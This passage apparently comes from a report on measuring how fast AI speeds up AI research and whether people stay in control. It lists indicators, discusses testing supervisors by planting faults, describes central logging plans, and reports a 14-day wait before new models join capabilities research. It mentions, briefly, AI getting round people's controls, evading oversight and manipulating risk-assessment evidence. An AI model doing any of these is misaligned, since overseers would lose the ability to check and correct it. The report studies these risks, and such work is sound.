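| Staff estimates of how much more they get done | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Speed of people's work, but not of overall progress |
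| How researchers divide their time | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Human involvement |
| High-stakes decisions made with AI | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Human involvement |
| Share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | Human involvement |
| Whether researchers keep moving to work that AI can't do | Toner and colleagues | Human involvement |
| Share of R&D spending that goes on computing instead of people | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Human involvement, indirectly |
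| Incidents in which AI gets round people's controls | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Whether oversight works |
| Tests of research skill | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | What AI could do, and neither speed nor involvement directly |

Most of these measures are easy to misread on their own. If researchers spend half as much time writing code, they may be using the time saved to choose experiments, in which case people still direct the research. They may instead be approving plans that they don't have time to read. Records of their time would need to distinguish between the two. The share of a laboratory's spending that goes to computing could rise because AI has replaced staff or because the laboratory has bought chips for a larger training run.

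Speed also matters less if safety work speeds up equally. In the laboratory that finishes a model every four weeks, AI tools might cut the testing time from six weeks to one, but capability scores would not show this. A laboratory would also have to record how long it takes to test each model and fix the faults it finds, to learn whether faster progress is outpacing the safeguards, as AISI fears.

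Human involvement is harder to reduce to one number because people's attention varies in quality. The share of Anthropic's work done under only high-level supervision rose sharply during 2026, which is strong evidence that people became less closely involved, but it doesn't show how much they still understood. A better test might be to plant a known fault in an AI-run project and see whether the supervisors find it, because that would show whether their supervision works.

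This evidence becomes harder to collect as AI does more of the research. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training that departs from the company's published principles. The policy also warns that AI might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. People would therefore need their own way to check the logs or the AI that reads them. Google has a separate, lower threshold for this danger. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model could evade basic oversight and seriously undermine human control. A model could reach that threshold without speeding up research or being able to run it alone.

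### Waiting 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. This measure suits a feedback loop that people still run, because staff decide when a new model starts contributing to the next one. It gives them two weeks to find faults before the model can influence its successor through that research.

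The two-week wait should slow progress very little, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 15 per cent more productive, waiting would set research back by slightly less than two days. If it would double productivity, the setback would be a week. Because the delay is so small, researchers lose little by trying the measure, but it can't offset a large acceleration. It also won't help keep people involved after the 14 days unless staff use the time to learn how the model works and where they need to supervise it.

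The same rule would slow the loop much more if it ran without people. If AI could complete a round of improvement in a week, a 14-day wait would make each round three times as long. A company racing its competitors would then have far more reason to shorten the wait or drop it.
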